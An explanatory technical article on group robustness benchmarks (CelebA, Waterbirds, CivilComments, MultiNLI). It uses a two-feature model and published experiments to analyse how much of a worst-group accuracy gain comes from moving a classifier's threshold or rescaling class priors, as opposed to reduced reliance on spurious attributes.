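# How much of a worst-group accuracy gain comes from moving the decision threshold or the class prior

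## Groups, worst-group accuracy and the parts of a classifier

A classifier trained on photographs or text can come to rely on a property that goes with the right answer in its training data but doesn't define it, such as the background behind a bird. It then fails on examples where that property is misleading. Researchers have developed training methods to prevent this, and they evaluate them by worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group of examples where the classifier does worst. On CelebA, a benchmark of celebrity faces, a standard hair-colour classifier scored 34.5% on its worst group and a robustly trained one scored 88.4%. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (Seo and Han, 2024) raised the standard classifier's score to 82.8% by changing a single number after training, without altering anything the network had learned. A rise in worst-group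 accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that a model has stopped using the misleading property.

### Groups and how to score them

The misleading property is the spurious attribute. In CelebA the label is hair colour (blond or not) and the spurious attribute is gender. A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one attribute value, so CelebA has four: blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men. A group's accuracy, Acc(g), is the fraction of its examples that the model labels correctly. Two summary figures follow from it, where p(g) is the share of group g in the data:

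worst-group accuracy = the minimum of Acc(g) over all groups

average accuracy = the sum of p(g) × Acc(g) over all groups

Average and worst-group accuracy can differ widely. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports that a standard CelebA model was 95.6% accurate on average. Its accuracy was 99.3% on non-blond men, 95.1% on non-blond women, 89.1% on blond women and 47.2% on blond men. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men among 19,962 images, so a model that mislabelled all of them could still average 99.1%. The small size of this group also makes worst-group accuracy noisy. One photograph changes it by more than half a point, and its standard error is almost four points when accuracy is near 50%.

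### Four benchmarks

Most of the experiments use the same four datasets. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) gives the group counts for each. The last column below gives the share of training examples with that attribute value that have the label, which shows how well one could guess the label from the attribute alone.

| Benchmark | Group (label, attribute) | Training examples | Share of training set | Share of label given attribute |
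| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | landbird, land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 98.4% |
| | landbird, water | 184 | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| | waterbird, land | 56 | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| | waterbird, water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 85.2% |
| CelebA | non-blond, female | 71,629 | 44.0% | 75.8% |
| | non-blond, male | 66,874 | 41.1% | 98.0% |
| | blond, female | 22,880 | 14.1% | 24.2% |
| | blond, male | 1,387 | 0.9% | 2.0% |
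| CivilComments | neutral, no identity | 148,186 | 55.1% | 92.1% |
| | neutral, identity | 90,337 | 33.6% | 83.6% |
| | toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| | toxic, identity | 17,784 | 6.6% | 16.4% |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% | 30.0% |
| | contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 5.4% | 76.1% |
| | entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 35.2% |
| | entailment, negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 10.4% |
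| | neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% | 34.8% |
| | neutral, negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 13.6% |

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears on both backgrounds equally often, so that the rare combinations are large enough to measure. Because a plain test average would reflect a different mix of groups from the training set, they report an average that weights each group by its share of the training data.

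The task in CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion or a race. There are two versions. Hill and colleagues merge all identities into one yes-or-no attribute, which gives the four groups above. Liu and colleagues score 16 overlapping groups, a toxic and a non-toxic one for each of eight identities. Worst-group accuracies from the two versions are not comparable.

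MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers who wrote the contradictions often used *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*, so the spurious attribute is the presence of one of these words.

CelebA and Waterbirds each have a rare class as well as a rare group, and the rare group belongs to the rare class. Blond people make up 15% of the CelebA training set, and waterbirds make up 23% of the Waterbirds training set. A standard model's failure on blond men could come from the link between hair and gender, or from a tendency to predict "not blond" because that is usually right. The last column suggests that this tendency matters a good deal on CelebA. Only 24% of the women are blond, so "not blond" is the better guess for both men and women if gender is the only information. In Waterbirds,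 85% of the images with a water background show waterbirds, so the background alone can make "waterbird" the better guess.

The errors follow the same pattern. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, the two weakest CelebA groups are both blond, while on Waterbirds their standard model was weak on one group from each class, with 72.6% accuracy on waterbirds on land and 73.3% on landbirds on water. MultiNLI's three classes each make up a third of the data, so a skewed class prior (the share of each class in the data) cannot cause the errors there.

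### Training with and without knowledge of the groups

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses model parameters that minimise the average loss over all training examples. It needs labels but no group information. Each group counts toward the average in proportion to its size, so blond men contribute 0.9% of the terms in CelebA. A large network can also memorise the few examples of a small group without learning anything that applies to new ones. With ordinary settings, the standard model that Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA correctly classified at least 99.9% of every training group but 41.1% of its worst test group.

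Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over the parameters: the maximum over g of (average loss in group g)

The group DRO algorithm keeps one weight per group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, then scales the network's update by the weight of the group it is training on. It must know the group of every training example, but not of any test example. It also needs strong regularisation (limits on how closely the network can fit its training data), because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss left to reduce in any group. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues got the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1%, from group DRO and standard training under ordinary settings. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 86.7% and standard training 37.8%.

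Just Train Twice (JTT) does not need group labels on the training set. Liu and colleagues first train a standard model for a limited number of epochs, then train a second model on data that repeats each example the first model got wrong many times. They use group labels only on a smaller validation set, to tune the length of the first stage, the number of repetitions and the other settings for worst-group accuracy. When they tuned for average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.1% to 40.6%.

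In CelebA, blond men were 10.4 times as frequent among the errors that JTT collects and repeats as in the training set. Blond women were 5.4 times as frequent, although they follow the usual pattern of hair and gender. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is because the blond label is rare. On Waterbirds, when they removed the waterbirds on water from the collected errors, worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 80.7%. So JTT partly corrects for a rare class.

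Subsampling to equal groups, the crudest of these methods, discards examples from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest, then runs standard training on the rest. It requires knowing the group of every training example, and it keeps only 224 of 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA. Reweighting instead keeps all the data and gives the small groups more weight in the loss. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that this works in small networks and fails in large ones. On CelebA, worst-group test error was 25.6% for their narrowest network and above 60% for wide ones that fitted the training set perfectly.

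Their explanation is that a large network can reach zero training error by using the spurious feature for the majority and memorising the exceptions, and that this takes less memorising than using a noisier core feature (a feature that carries the label itself). Once the groups are equal in size, there are as many exceptions as examples that fit the spurious feature, so using it no longer reduces the amount of memorising.

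Balancing the groups also balances the classes, at least when every class has the same number of groups. Subsampling CelebA to 1,387 images per group raises the share of training images with blond hair from 15% to 50%, so it changes the class prior as well as removing the correlation between hair color and gender. If worst-group accuracy then improves, the gain could come from either change or both.

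### Features, last-layer weights and offset

To pull them apart it helps to take the classifier itself to pieces. All the layers of a network except the last turn an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), the features. In a two-class problem the last layer then computes a single score, the logit:

z(x) = w · φ(x) + b

Here w holds one weight per feature, and b is a constant called the offset. The model predicts "blond" when z(x) is above zero. Changing the offset is equivalent to moving the decision threshold. For example, adding 1 to b has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0 to −1.

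Class scaling, which multiplies each class's predicted probability by a fixed factor, also shifts the offset. Suppose the model gives "blond" the probability p, and we multiply p by s and leave the other class unchanged. The prediction is then "blond" when s · p > 1 − p. Since z = ln(p / (1 − p)), this is equivalent to z + ln s > 0, so a factor of 5 adds about 1.6 to the offset. With three classes, as in MultiNLI, each class has its own weights and offset, and only the differences between classes matter.

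After standard training, one can keep φ fixed and change the rest of the classifier. The smallest change is to a single offset. This flips decisions in only one direction, for example from "not blond" to "blond", so accuracy cannot fall in either blond group or rise in either non-blond group. Choosing the offset requires a validation set with known groups.

A finer adjustment uses a separate offset for each value of the spurious attribute, for example one for men and another for women. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) proposed such attribute-dependent thresholds in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation* after they saw that a standard model's logits were shifted by a consistent amount for rare groups. These thresholds require knowing the attribute for every new input. When it is unknown, Seo and Han train a second classifier to estimate it.

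The largest of these adjustments replaces both w and b. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, keep the features frozen and fit a new last layer on held-out data. This is called deep feature reweighting when the held-out data contain every group equally. For a ResNet-50, the image network used for many CelebA and Waterbirds results, it means fitting 2,048 weights per output instead of one or two numbers. The new layer can do everything a single offset can, and it can also imitate attribute-dependent offsets if a linear rule can predict the attribute from the features.

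### Two meanings of "relies on the attribute"

That proviso points to an ambiguity. People say that a model relies on gender when its features encode gender, and they also say it when its output responds to gender. Take two inputs x and x′ that differ in the spurious attribute and in nothing else. The change in the logit is

z(x′) − z(x) = w · (φ(x′) − φ(x))

The features encode the attribute if φ(x′) and φ(x) differ systematically. The output responds to the attribute if w · (φ(x′) − φ(x)) is nonzero. A model can encode gender but give it no weight, in which case the logit for hair colour is the same for both inputs. Below, reliance means the output's response to the attribute.

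The offset b drops out of the equation, so changing a single offset leaves the logit's response to the attribute unchanged, even if worst-group accuracy changes. Decisions may flip more or less often, because the threshold now falls in a different part of the logit range. Separate offsets for each attribute value add a constant to the right-hand side and can cancel the response on average. New weights can shrink the response. None of these adjustments changes what the features encode.

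The usual test of whether features encode an attribute is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from the frozen features. On CelebA, *BiasFlow* (2026) treats a gender probe's accuracy as a measure of how recoverable gender is, "not use by the original Blond classifier". Evidence for distinguishing encoding from use goes back to Elazar and colleagues (2021). According to the summary in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they removed a property from a language model's internal representation, measured how the model's behaviour changed, and found that probe accuracy was not correlated with the property's importance to the task.

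Tests of response look at a model's outputs. *UNMASK* (2026) describes one for text classifiers. It takes the examples where a cue is present but the true label contradicts it, and checks whether the model predicts the cue's usual label more often than it does when the cue is absent. This is only a screen before tests on edited texts, because it compares rates of predicted labels, which change with the threshold, and because the texts with and without the cue may differ in other ways.

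### The recovered share

To say how much of a robust method's gain a cheap adjustment achieves, one can divide one rise in worst-group accuracy by the other:

recovered share = (adjusted model − standard model) / (robust model − standard model)

Liu and colleagues used the same ratio, with JTT in place of the adjusted model, to report that JTT closes 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO. That 75% is a mean, and the ratio varies widely by benchmark, from about 48% on MultiNLI to 75% on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA and 95% on CivilComments.

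The choice of robust model matters at least as much as the adjustment. In Seo and Han's CelebA runs, one scaling factor recovers 90% of the gain from group DRO and 91% of the gain from subsampling to equal groups. The same adjusted model recovers 119% of the gain from JTT, which reached only 75.1% worst-group accuracy in those runs. Group DRO is the most sensible default for the comparison, since it uses the group label of every training example, and Liu and colleagues treat it as an upper bound for methods that do not.

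The recovered share also depends on the size of the gap between standard training and group DRO. On CelebA the scaled model ended 5.6 points short of group DRO, which is small against a gap of 54 points. On MultiNLI, where Liu and colleagues found a gap of 9.8 points, the same shortfall would leave a recovered share of 43%. On FMoW, a benchmark of satellite images from different regions and years, Seo and Han measured lower worst-group accuracy for group DRO (33.7%) than for standard training (34.5%), so the denominator is negative and the ratio is meaningless.

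## A worked example: what moving a threshold can and cannot fix

The offset and the response to the attribute can both drag down worst-group accuracy, and a benchmark score mixes their effects. A model with two features and three parameters keeps them apart. Let the label y and the spurious attribute a each be +1 or −1, and let the logit be

z = αy + βa + b + ε

where ε is noise from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The model predicts the sign of z. Here α is the strength of the core feature, β is the strength of the spurious one, and b is the offset.

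The set-up comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who generated one feature from y and another from a, each with its own normal noise. Any weighted sum of those two features plus a constant has the form above once it is divided by the standard deviation of its noise. The division changes no prediction, because the sign of the score stays the same, and it puts α, β and b in units of the logit's noise.

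### Four group accuracies

A prediction is right when y and z have the same sign, so that yz > 0. Since y² = 1, multiplying the logit by y gives

yz = α + βya + by + yε

and yε is again standard normal noise. The accuracy of group (y, a) is therefore

Acc(y, a) = Φ(α + βya + by)

where Φ(t), the normal cumulative distribution, is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t. For orientation, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84.1% and Φ(2) is 97.7%.

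The term βya is positive in both groups where the attribute agrees with the label and negative in both groups where it conflicts. The term by has one sign for a whole class, so the offset helps one class at the other's expense. If β is at least 0, the worst group is the conflicting group in whichever class the offset works against:

worst-group accuracy = Φ(α − β − |b|)

Moving the threshold can reduce |b| to zero, which gives a worst-group accuracy of Φ(α − β). No single offset does better, because any further shift that raises accuracy on one conflicting group lowers it on the other.

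### Numbers like CelebA's

Setting A imitates a standard model on CelebA, with α = 2, β = 1 and b = −1.5. Blond is y = +1, female is a = +1, and the group shares are close to CelebA's.

| Group | Share | Accuracy | b = −1.5 | b = 0 | b = 0 and β = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| blond women (+,+) | 14% | Φ(α + β + b) | 93.3% | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| blond men (+,−) | 1% | Φ(α − β + b) | 30.9% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
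| non-blond men (−,−) | 41% | Φ(α + β − b) | 100.0% | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| non-blond women (−,+) | 44% | Φ(α − β − b) | 99.4% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| average | | | 98.1% | 92.8% | 97.7% |
| worst group | | | 30.9% | 84.1% | 97.7% |

Setting the offset to zero raises worst-group accuracy by 53 points while β stays at 1. Seo and Han measured a similar pattern on CelebA, where one scaling factor raised a standard model's worst-group accuracy by about 48 points and the plain mean of the four group accuracies from 77.7% to 91.2%. In setting A, that mean rises from 80.9% to 92.0%. A model whose reliance never changes can therefore produce gains of the size they saw, though the resemblance doesn't prove that a real network works like this.

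In exchange, average accuracy falls from 98.1% to 92.8%. Nearly all of the loss comes from non-blond women, who make up 44% of the data and lose 15 points. Blond men gain 53 points, but at 1% of the data they add only half a point to the average. Seo and Han's standard model has a slightly higher average after scaling, 95.8%, because they chose a separate scaling factor for each measure. The factor that gives 95.8% is not the one that gives the worst-group gain.

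Removing β as well as b lowers average accuracy by only 0.4 points in setting A. Average accuracy therefore distinguishes the two repairs in this example, because moving the threshold improves the worst group by adding mistakes on a large group, whereas removing the model's use of the attribute adds few mistakes overall. Real cases are less clear. Group DRO on CelebA lost 2.3 points of average accuracy in Seo and Han's runs, which would fit a method that partly shifts the threshold and partly reduces use of the attribute.

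### What happens when the attribute flips

Changing a from −1 to +1 with y and ε fixed changes the logit by 2β. In setting A, this change is 2 both before and after the offset change, so reliance on a does not change.

The share of decisions that flip does change, and in setting A it goes up. Flipping the attribute changes the decision when the rest of the logit, αy + b + ε, lies between −β and β. These are the examples that the model gets right when the attribute agrees with the label and wrong when it conflicts. The share of such examples in a class is therefore the gap between its two group accuracies:

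flip share for class y = Φ(α + β + by) − Φ(α − β + by)

At b = −1.5, this share is about 62% for blond people and 0.6% for everyone else. Blond people are 15% of the data, so the overall share is about 0.15 × 62% + 0.85 × 0.6%, or 9.9%. At b = 0, the share is 15.7% in both classes and overall.

Nothing about the features or their weights has changed between the two figures. At b = −1.5 the decision boundary sits far from the non-blond majority, so a shift of 2 rarely carries a non-blond person across it. Moving the boundary to zero puts many more of them within reach. Someone who counted flips among blond people only would see a large fall and could easily take it for a drop in reliance, while a count over the whole test set would point the other way. Neither count says anything about β unless the offset is held in view. (Measures that depend only on how the model ranks examples ignore b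 altogether.)

### Numbers like Waterbirds'

In setting B, α = 2, β = 1.3 and b = −0.2. Worst-group accuracy is Φ(0.5), or 69.1%, on waterbirds photographed on land. Accuracy is 81.6% on landbirds on water, the other conflicting group, and above 99.9% on both agreeing groups. Setting b to zero gives both conflicting groups an accuracy of Φ(0.7), or 75.8%. The gain is under 7 points because there was little offset to remove. Removing β as well would again give 97.7%.

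Moving the threshold can help even less on real Waterbirds models. In the standard model from *Just Train Twice*, the two weak groups belong to opposite classes and their accuracies differ by less than a point, so the formulas limit the gain in worst-group accuracy to less than half a point.

Suppose a perfect robust method reached 97.7% in both settings. Changing the offset alone would then recover 80% of the gain in setting A and 23% in setting B. The model in A does rely less on its shortcut, as its smaller β shows, but the recovered share also depends on the initial value of b. With α and β as in setting A and b = −0.68, the standard model would start at 62.6% instead of 30.9%, and the recovered share would drop from 80% to 61% with no change in reliance.

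That matters because published baselines on CelebA differ by this much. The standard model in *Just Train Twice* scored about 13 points higher on its worst group than Seo and Han's, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists one at 62.6%, 28 points higher than Seo and Han's. Those models differ in architecture and training, so the offset may not be the whole reason, but offset differences alone could produce a spread that large.

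### Class scaling and the class prior

An offset that removes b can be chosen by trial on a validation set or calculated from the class prior. Either offset can be applied by scaling class probabilities, since multiplying a class's probability by a factor adds the factor's logarithm to that class's logit. This equivalence holds for any number of classes, and Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) use it in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* to turn their scaling method into a logit adjustment. In setting A, undoing b = −1.5 takes a ratio of e^1.5, about 4.5, between the two classes' factors if the logit's noise has a standard deviation of 1, and e^3, about 20, if the standard deviation is 2. The size of a scaling factor is therefore, by itself, a poor measure of how badly placed the threshold was.

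The factor that the class prior calls for follows from Bayes' rule. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derived it for classifiers trained on data with the wrong class proportions, such as a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Write π(y) for the share of class y. In the old data,

p_old(y | x) = p(x | y) · π_old(y) / p_old(x)

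Now let the class shares change while p(x | y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays as it was. The same equation holds with the new quantities, and dividing one by the other cancels p(x | y):

p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) · [π_new(y) / π_old(y)] · [p_old(x) / p_new(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class, so it cannot affect which class wins. Taking logarithms, the correction is

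new logit of y = old logit of y + log(π_new(y) / π_old(y))

Changing the CelebA class prior from 15% blond to 50% adds log(0.50 / 0.15) = 1.20 to the blond logit and log(0.50 / 0.85) = −0.53 to the non-blond logit, so their difference z rises by 1.73.

When the assumption holds, the correction works well. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes, then tested it on sets where one class made up 10% to 90% of the cases. At 10%, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. At 50%, accuracy was 87.0% with or without it, because the class shares matched those in training. When the new shares are unknown, their procedure starts from the training shares, corrects the probabilities, averages the corrected probabilities over the new data to get a better estimate of the shares, and repeats until the estimate settles. This procedure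 reached 93.6% accuracy at the 10% setting.

The rule needs accurate probabilities, which neural networks often don't produce, as Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) point out in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*. They multiply the log-prior term by a tunable constant to compensate. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that a trained network has an effective prior of its own, which one should estimate from its predictions and use instead of the class frequencies. Wei and colleagues prove a bound on how far their scaled classifier can fall short of the best one. The bound has one term for validation-set size and another for errors in the original probabilities, and more validation data shrinks only the first.

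### When the mix inside a class changes

The more serious problem for worst-group accuracy is the assumption that each class looks the same inside. A class is a mixture of its groups:

p(x | y) = sum over a of p(a | y) · p(x | y, a)

If the share of men among blond people changes, p(x | blond) changes, even if blond men and blond women each look the same as before. Men are about 6% of the blond class in the CelebA training set, but worst-group accuracy gives them the same weight as blond women, as if they were half the class. According to its abstract, *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes modeling changes in the distributions within classes as shifts in the shares of subclasses, which here are the groups. The abstract also says that class-prior corrections may fail when these distributions change.

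With setting A's α = 2 and β = 1, average accuracy under the training shares is highest with the threshold at b ≈ −1.21. Average accuracy is then 98.3% and accuracy on blond men is 41.7%, so maximising average accuracy explains much of setting A's offset. Correcting perfectly calibrated probabilities for a change in the class prior from 15% to 50% blond moves the threshold to b ≈ −0.68, where the two classes are equally likely to have produced the score, and raises accuracy on blond men to 62.6%. Balancing all four groups would move it to b = 0 and raise that accuracy to 84.1%. The class prior accounts for just under half of the −1.21 offset. The rest remains because 14 of every 15 blond people in the mixture are women, whose scores lie far above the boundary, so a threshold well above zero misclassifies few blond people.

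Correcting for group shares requires knowing each input's attribute. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best predictor for average accuracy over equally weighted groups subtracts log P(y, a) from the logit of y, where P(y, a) is the group's share of the training data. This assumes that each input has one definite attribute value. With setting A's shares, z needs to rise by log(0.44 / 0.14) = 1.1 for women and by log(0.41 / 0.01) = 3.7 for men, whereas the class-prior correction adds 1.7 for everyone. In the two-feature model, a separate offset for each attribute value could cancel βa completely.

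### The published formulas leave out the offset

Park and colleagues derive a formula for worst-group error that splits it into a spurious part and a core part. They assume that each group's features follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, and take the average difference between class means (the core direction) and between attribute means (the spurious direction). Each part is the length of one of these directions times its alignment with the classifier's weights, in noise units:

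worst-group error = Φ(½ · spurious part − ½ · core part)

when the rare groups are the worst ones, as they usually are. The parts are differences between means at +1 and −1, so half of each is just β or α. The formula says that worst-group accuracy is Φ(α − β), which is the result above with |b| missing.

An intermediate step in their proof gives each group's error for a classifier with any offset. The offset then disappears because they set the class shares to one half each, treat the rare groups as almost absent, and put the threshold midway between the two common groups. These assumptions are reasonable for isolating the effect of a spurious correlation, and they roughly suit Waterbirds. On CelebA, where the class shares are 15% and 85%, the assumptions leave out the part of the error that a threshold can fix. In setting A the formula would give 84.1% for a model that scores 30.9%.

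Related theory has the same gap. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2022) allows unequal class shares in its data model, but its linear classifier has no constant term, so its worst-group accuracy is also Φ(α − β) in the notation here. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar normal model to calculate how much a single classifier loses against separate classifiers for the easy and hard parts of a class. With a core strength of 1 and a spurious strength of 2, it calculates that the single classifier's worst-group error is 14.6 points higher. Its formula also contains only the two strengths.

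So when one of these analyses motivates a training method that raises worst-group accuracy on CelebA, the increase doesn't confirm the analysis. Park and colleagues' method reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy there, against 62.6% for standard training. Their plots also show that worst-group accuracy falls as the spurious part grows and rises with the core part. This is evidence for the α − β account, but it doesn't show how much of the 29-point gain came from a better-placed threshold.

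### Where the example stops being reliable

The two-feature model assumes equal noise in every group and an attribute that shifts the logit by the same amount in both classes. Park and colleagues defend the shared-noise assumption by citing work that found similar covariances across groups in deep networks' features. Applying Φ⁻¹ to real accuracies turns each one into a distance from the threshold, which allows a rough check of the model. For the CelebA model in *Just Train Twice*, the gap between women and men is 1.3 among blond people (89.1% accuracy for women, 47.2% for men) and 0.8 among the rest (95.1% for women, 99.3% for men). Under the two-feature model, both gaps should equal 2β. The attribute shifts the logit in the predicted direction in both classes, but it seems to matter more for blond people, or else the noise is different there.

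Unequal noise or shifts would move the best offset away from b = 0 and change how much it recovers, but with a single offset, raising one class's accuracy would still lower the other's. If the noise is normal and equally wide in each group, the four accuracies for the same model imply that the best offset would raise worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to about 79%.

Sagawa and colleagues mention that real groups can also differ in ways unrelated to the attribute, such as having more label noise. If 10% of the labels in a group were wrong at random, its measured accuracy could not exceed 90% on average, whatever the values of α, β and b. Neither adjusting the threshold nor training that removed the shortcut entirely would close that gap.

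## One scaling factor per class: experiments on image and text benchmarks

If the two-feature model is right, moving the threshold should help a standard model a lot on CelebA, where the rare group belongs to a rare class, and much less on Waterbirds. Seo and Han tried the adjustment on four benchmarks, and Wei and colleagues (ICLR 2023) separately tried it on two of those. Both teams took networks trained in the standard way, multiplied the predicted class probabilities by constants and changed nothing else.

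### Searching for the factors

In Seo and Han's notation the scaled prediction is

predicted class = the class c with the largest s_c × ŷ_c

where ŷ_c is the network's score for class c and s_c is that class's factor. The candidate values for each factor are powers of 1.05, from 1.05^−200 to 1.05^200. That covers everything from about 1/17,000 to 17,000, and with two classes each step moves the logit by about 0.05. For every candidate they measure accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They keep the factor that does best on whichever measure they want to maximise and apply it unchanged to the test set. The measure can be worst-group accuracy, average accuracy, or the plain mean of the group accuracies, which they call unbiased accuracy.

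With two classes, only the ratio of the factors matters, so there is one number to find. With many classes, searching all combinations is impractical, so a greedy search picks the best factor for one class, holds it fixed, then moves to the next. On FairFace, a face dataset with nine classes, the greedy search raised worst-group accuracy from 15.8% to 19.2%. A search over the full grid reached 19.0%, so the shortcut did not reduce the gain there. The reported time for the greedy search is a few minutes or less, even with 1,000 classes.

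The method needs group labels on the validation set, but not many. On CelebA, the scaled model reached 82.8% worst-group accuracy with the full validation set, 82.4% with a tenth of it and 79.2% with one hundredth. CelebA's validation set is about the size of its test set, so one hundredth is roughly 200 photographs, of which perhaps two show blond men. Two examples can be enough because there is only one number to fit, and the larger groups limit how large it can get, since too large a factor starts to misclassify non-blond women. The result still depends heavily on which photographs are sampled, and the standard deviation across runs grew from 3.3 points to 10.3.

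Each candidate factor gives an average accuracy and a worst-group accuracy. Plotting these pairs gives a curve, and the unscaled model is one point on it. As the factor for "blond" rises from 1, the standard CelebA model's worst-group accuracy rises, while its average accuracy rises slightly and then falls. In the two-feature model, α, β and the group shares fix the shape of the curve. The offset b only determines where the unscaled model lies on it, so models that differ only in b have the same curve.

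A similar trade-off appears during training. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) adds a correction for group shares to the loss and varies its strength from zero to twice the theoretical value, using features from CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures. As the correction grew, average accuracy fell steadily on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift (another image benchmark with misleading cues), while worst-group accuracy generally peaked near the theoretical value.

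### Four benchmarks before and after scaling

Seo and Han used a different pretrained network for each benchmark: ResNet-18 for CelebA, ResNet-50 for Waterbirds, DistilBERT for CivilComments and DenseNet-121 for FMoW. They averaged results over three training runs of each method. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, and its last column gives the recovered share, with unscaled group DRO as the robust model.

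| Benchmark | Standard | Standard, scaled | Group DRO | Group DRO, scaled | Recovered share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 34.5 | 82.8 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 90% |
| Waterbirds | 76.3 | 81.6 | 88.0 | 89.1 | 45% |
| CivilComments | 54.5 | 65.5 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 83% |
| FMoW | 34.5 | 35.7 | 33.7 | 36.0 | undefined |

The recovered share is high on the two benchmarks with the rarest classes. Blond people make up 15% of the CelebA training set and toxic comments about 11% of CivilComments, compared with 23% for waterbirds. Three benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, and neither team ran experiments on MultiNLI, which would have been a sharper test because its classes are evenly sized.

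The Waterbirds gain of 5.3 points is close to the 6.7 points in setting B of the worked example. It is so small because the new threshold mostly moves errors from one conflicting group to the other, which raises the minimum group accuracy but has almost no effect on the mean. Scaling raised unbiased accuracy by 13.5 points on CelebA, but only from 89.4% to 89.8% on Waterbirds. When the recovered share is calculated from unbiased accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, it rises from 90% to 94% on CelebA and falls from 45% to 13% on Waterbirds.

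Scaling also reduced the standard deviation of the standard model's worst-group accuracy across runs from 6.8 points to 1.2 on CivilComments and from 6.1 to 3.3 on CelebA, but raised it from 0.8 to 1.9 on Waterbirds. Much of the variation between runs of a standard model therefore seems to come from where its threshold ends up. The large variation before scaling also makes the 83% share for CivilComments less certain. With everything else the same, the share would be 66% if the unscaled baseline were one standard deviation higher and 89% if it were one standard deviation lower.

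On FMoW, scaled group DRO does better than standard training, and dividing by that gain instead would give a share of 80%. This ratio means little, because the gains are 1.2 and 1.5 points and the run-to-run standard deviations are between 1.4 and 2.4. Scaling also has less room to help on FMoW. Its five groups are regions of the world, each containing many kinds of building and land use, so no class factor can favour one region directly. The training, validation and test photographs also come from different years, and factors that suit the validation years may not suit the test years.

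A threshold change can have the opposite effect if the groups are defined differently. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, the groups are demographic, so each contains examples of both labels.

This 2025 paper examines a threshold adjustment that targets balanced accuracy, the mean of a group's accuracy on positive and on negative examples. The adjustment lowered plain worst-group accuracy by 13.3 points but worst-group balanced accuracy by only 3.2 points. When one label is much more common within a group, a model can raise its plain accuracy by favoring that label, and a threshold that treats the labels equally removes this gain. In CelebA each group has only one label, so the same kind of threshold change raises worst-group accuracy.

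### The price in average accuracy

The scaled CelebA model reaches its 82.8% worst-group accuracy and 95.8% average accuracy at two different scaling factors. Seo and Han's supplementary results include all the measures at each setting. Each cell in the table below gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Model | Unscaled | Scaled for the worst group | Scaled for the average |
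| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | standard | 34.5 / 95.5 | 82.1 / 92.2 | 45.0 / 95.8 |
| CelebA | group DRO | 88.4 / 93.2 | 89.7 / 93.7 | 64.9 / 93.9 |
| Waterbirds | standard | 76.3 / 97.2 | 81.6 / 97.2 | 79.1 / 97.5 |
| Waterbirds | group DRO | 88.0 / 95.8 | 89.1 / 96.4 | 80.9 / 97.1 |

(The 82.1% differs slightly from the 82.8% in the main results, well within the variation between runs.)

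On CelebA, the setting that is best for the worst group lowers average accuracy from 95.5% to 92.2%. With it, the classifier correctly labels about 86 more of the 180 blond men in the test set but makes about 660 more mistakes overall, net of that gain. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the classifier is for. On Waterbirds, the same kind of setting does not measurably lower average accuracy, partly because the two conflicting groups count for only 5% of the average there.

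### Comparing whole curves

Since a user can move a trained model along its curve in seconds, comparing methods at whatever point training happened to leave them is somewhat arbitrary. Seo and Han propose a single number for the whole curve, the robust coverage:

robust coverage = the integral over c from 0 to 1 of (the highest worst-group accuracy among factor settings whose average accuracy is at least c)

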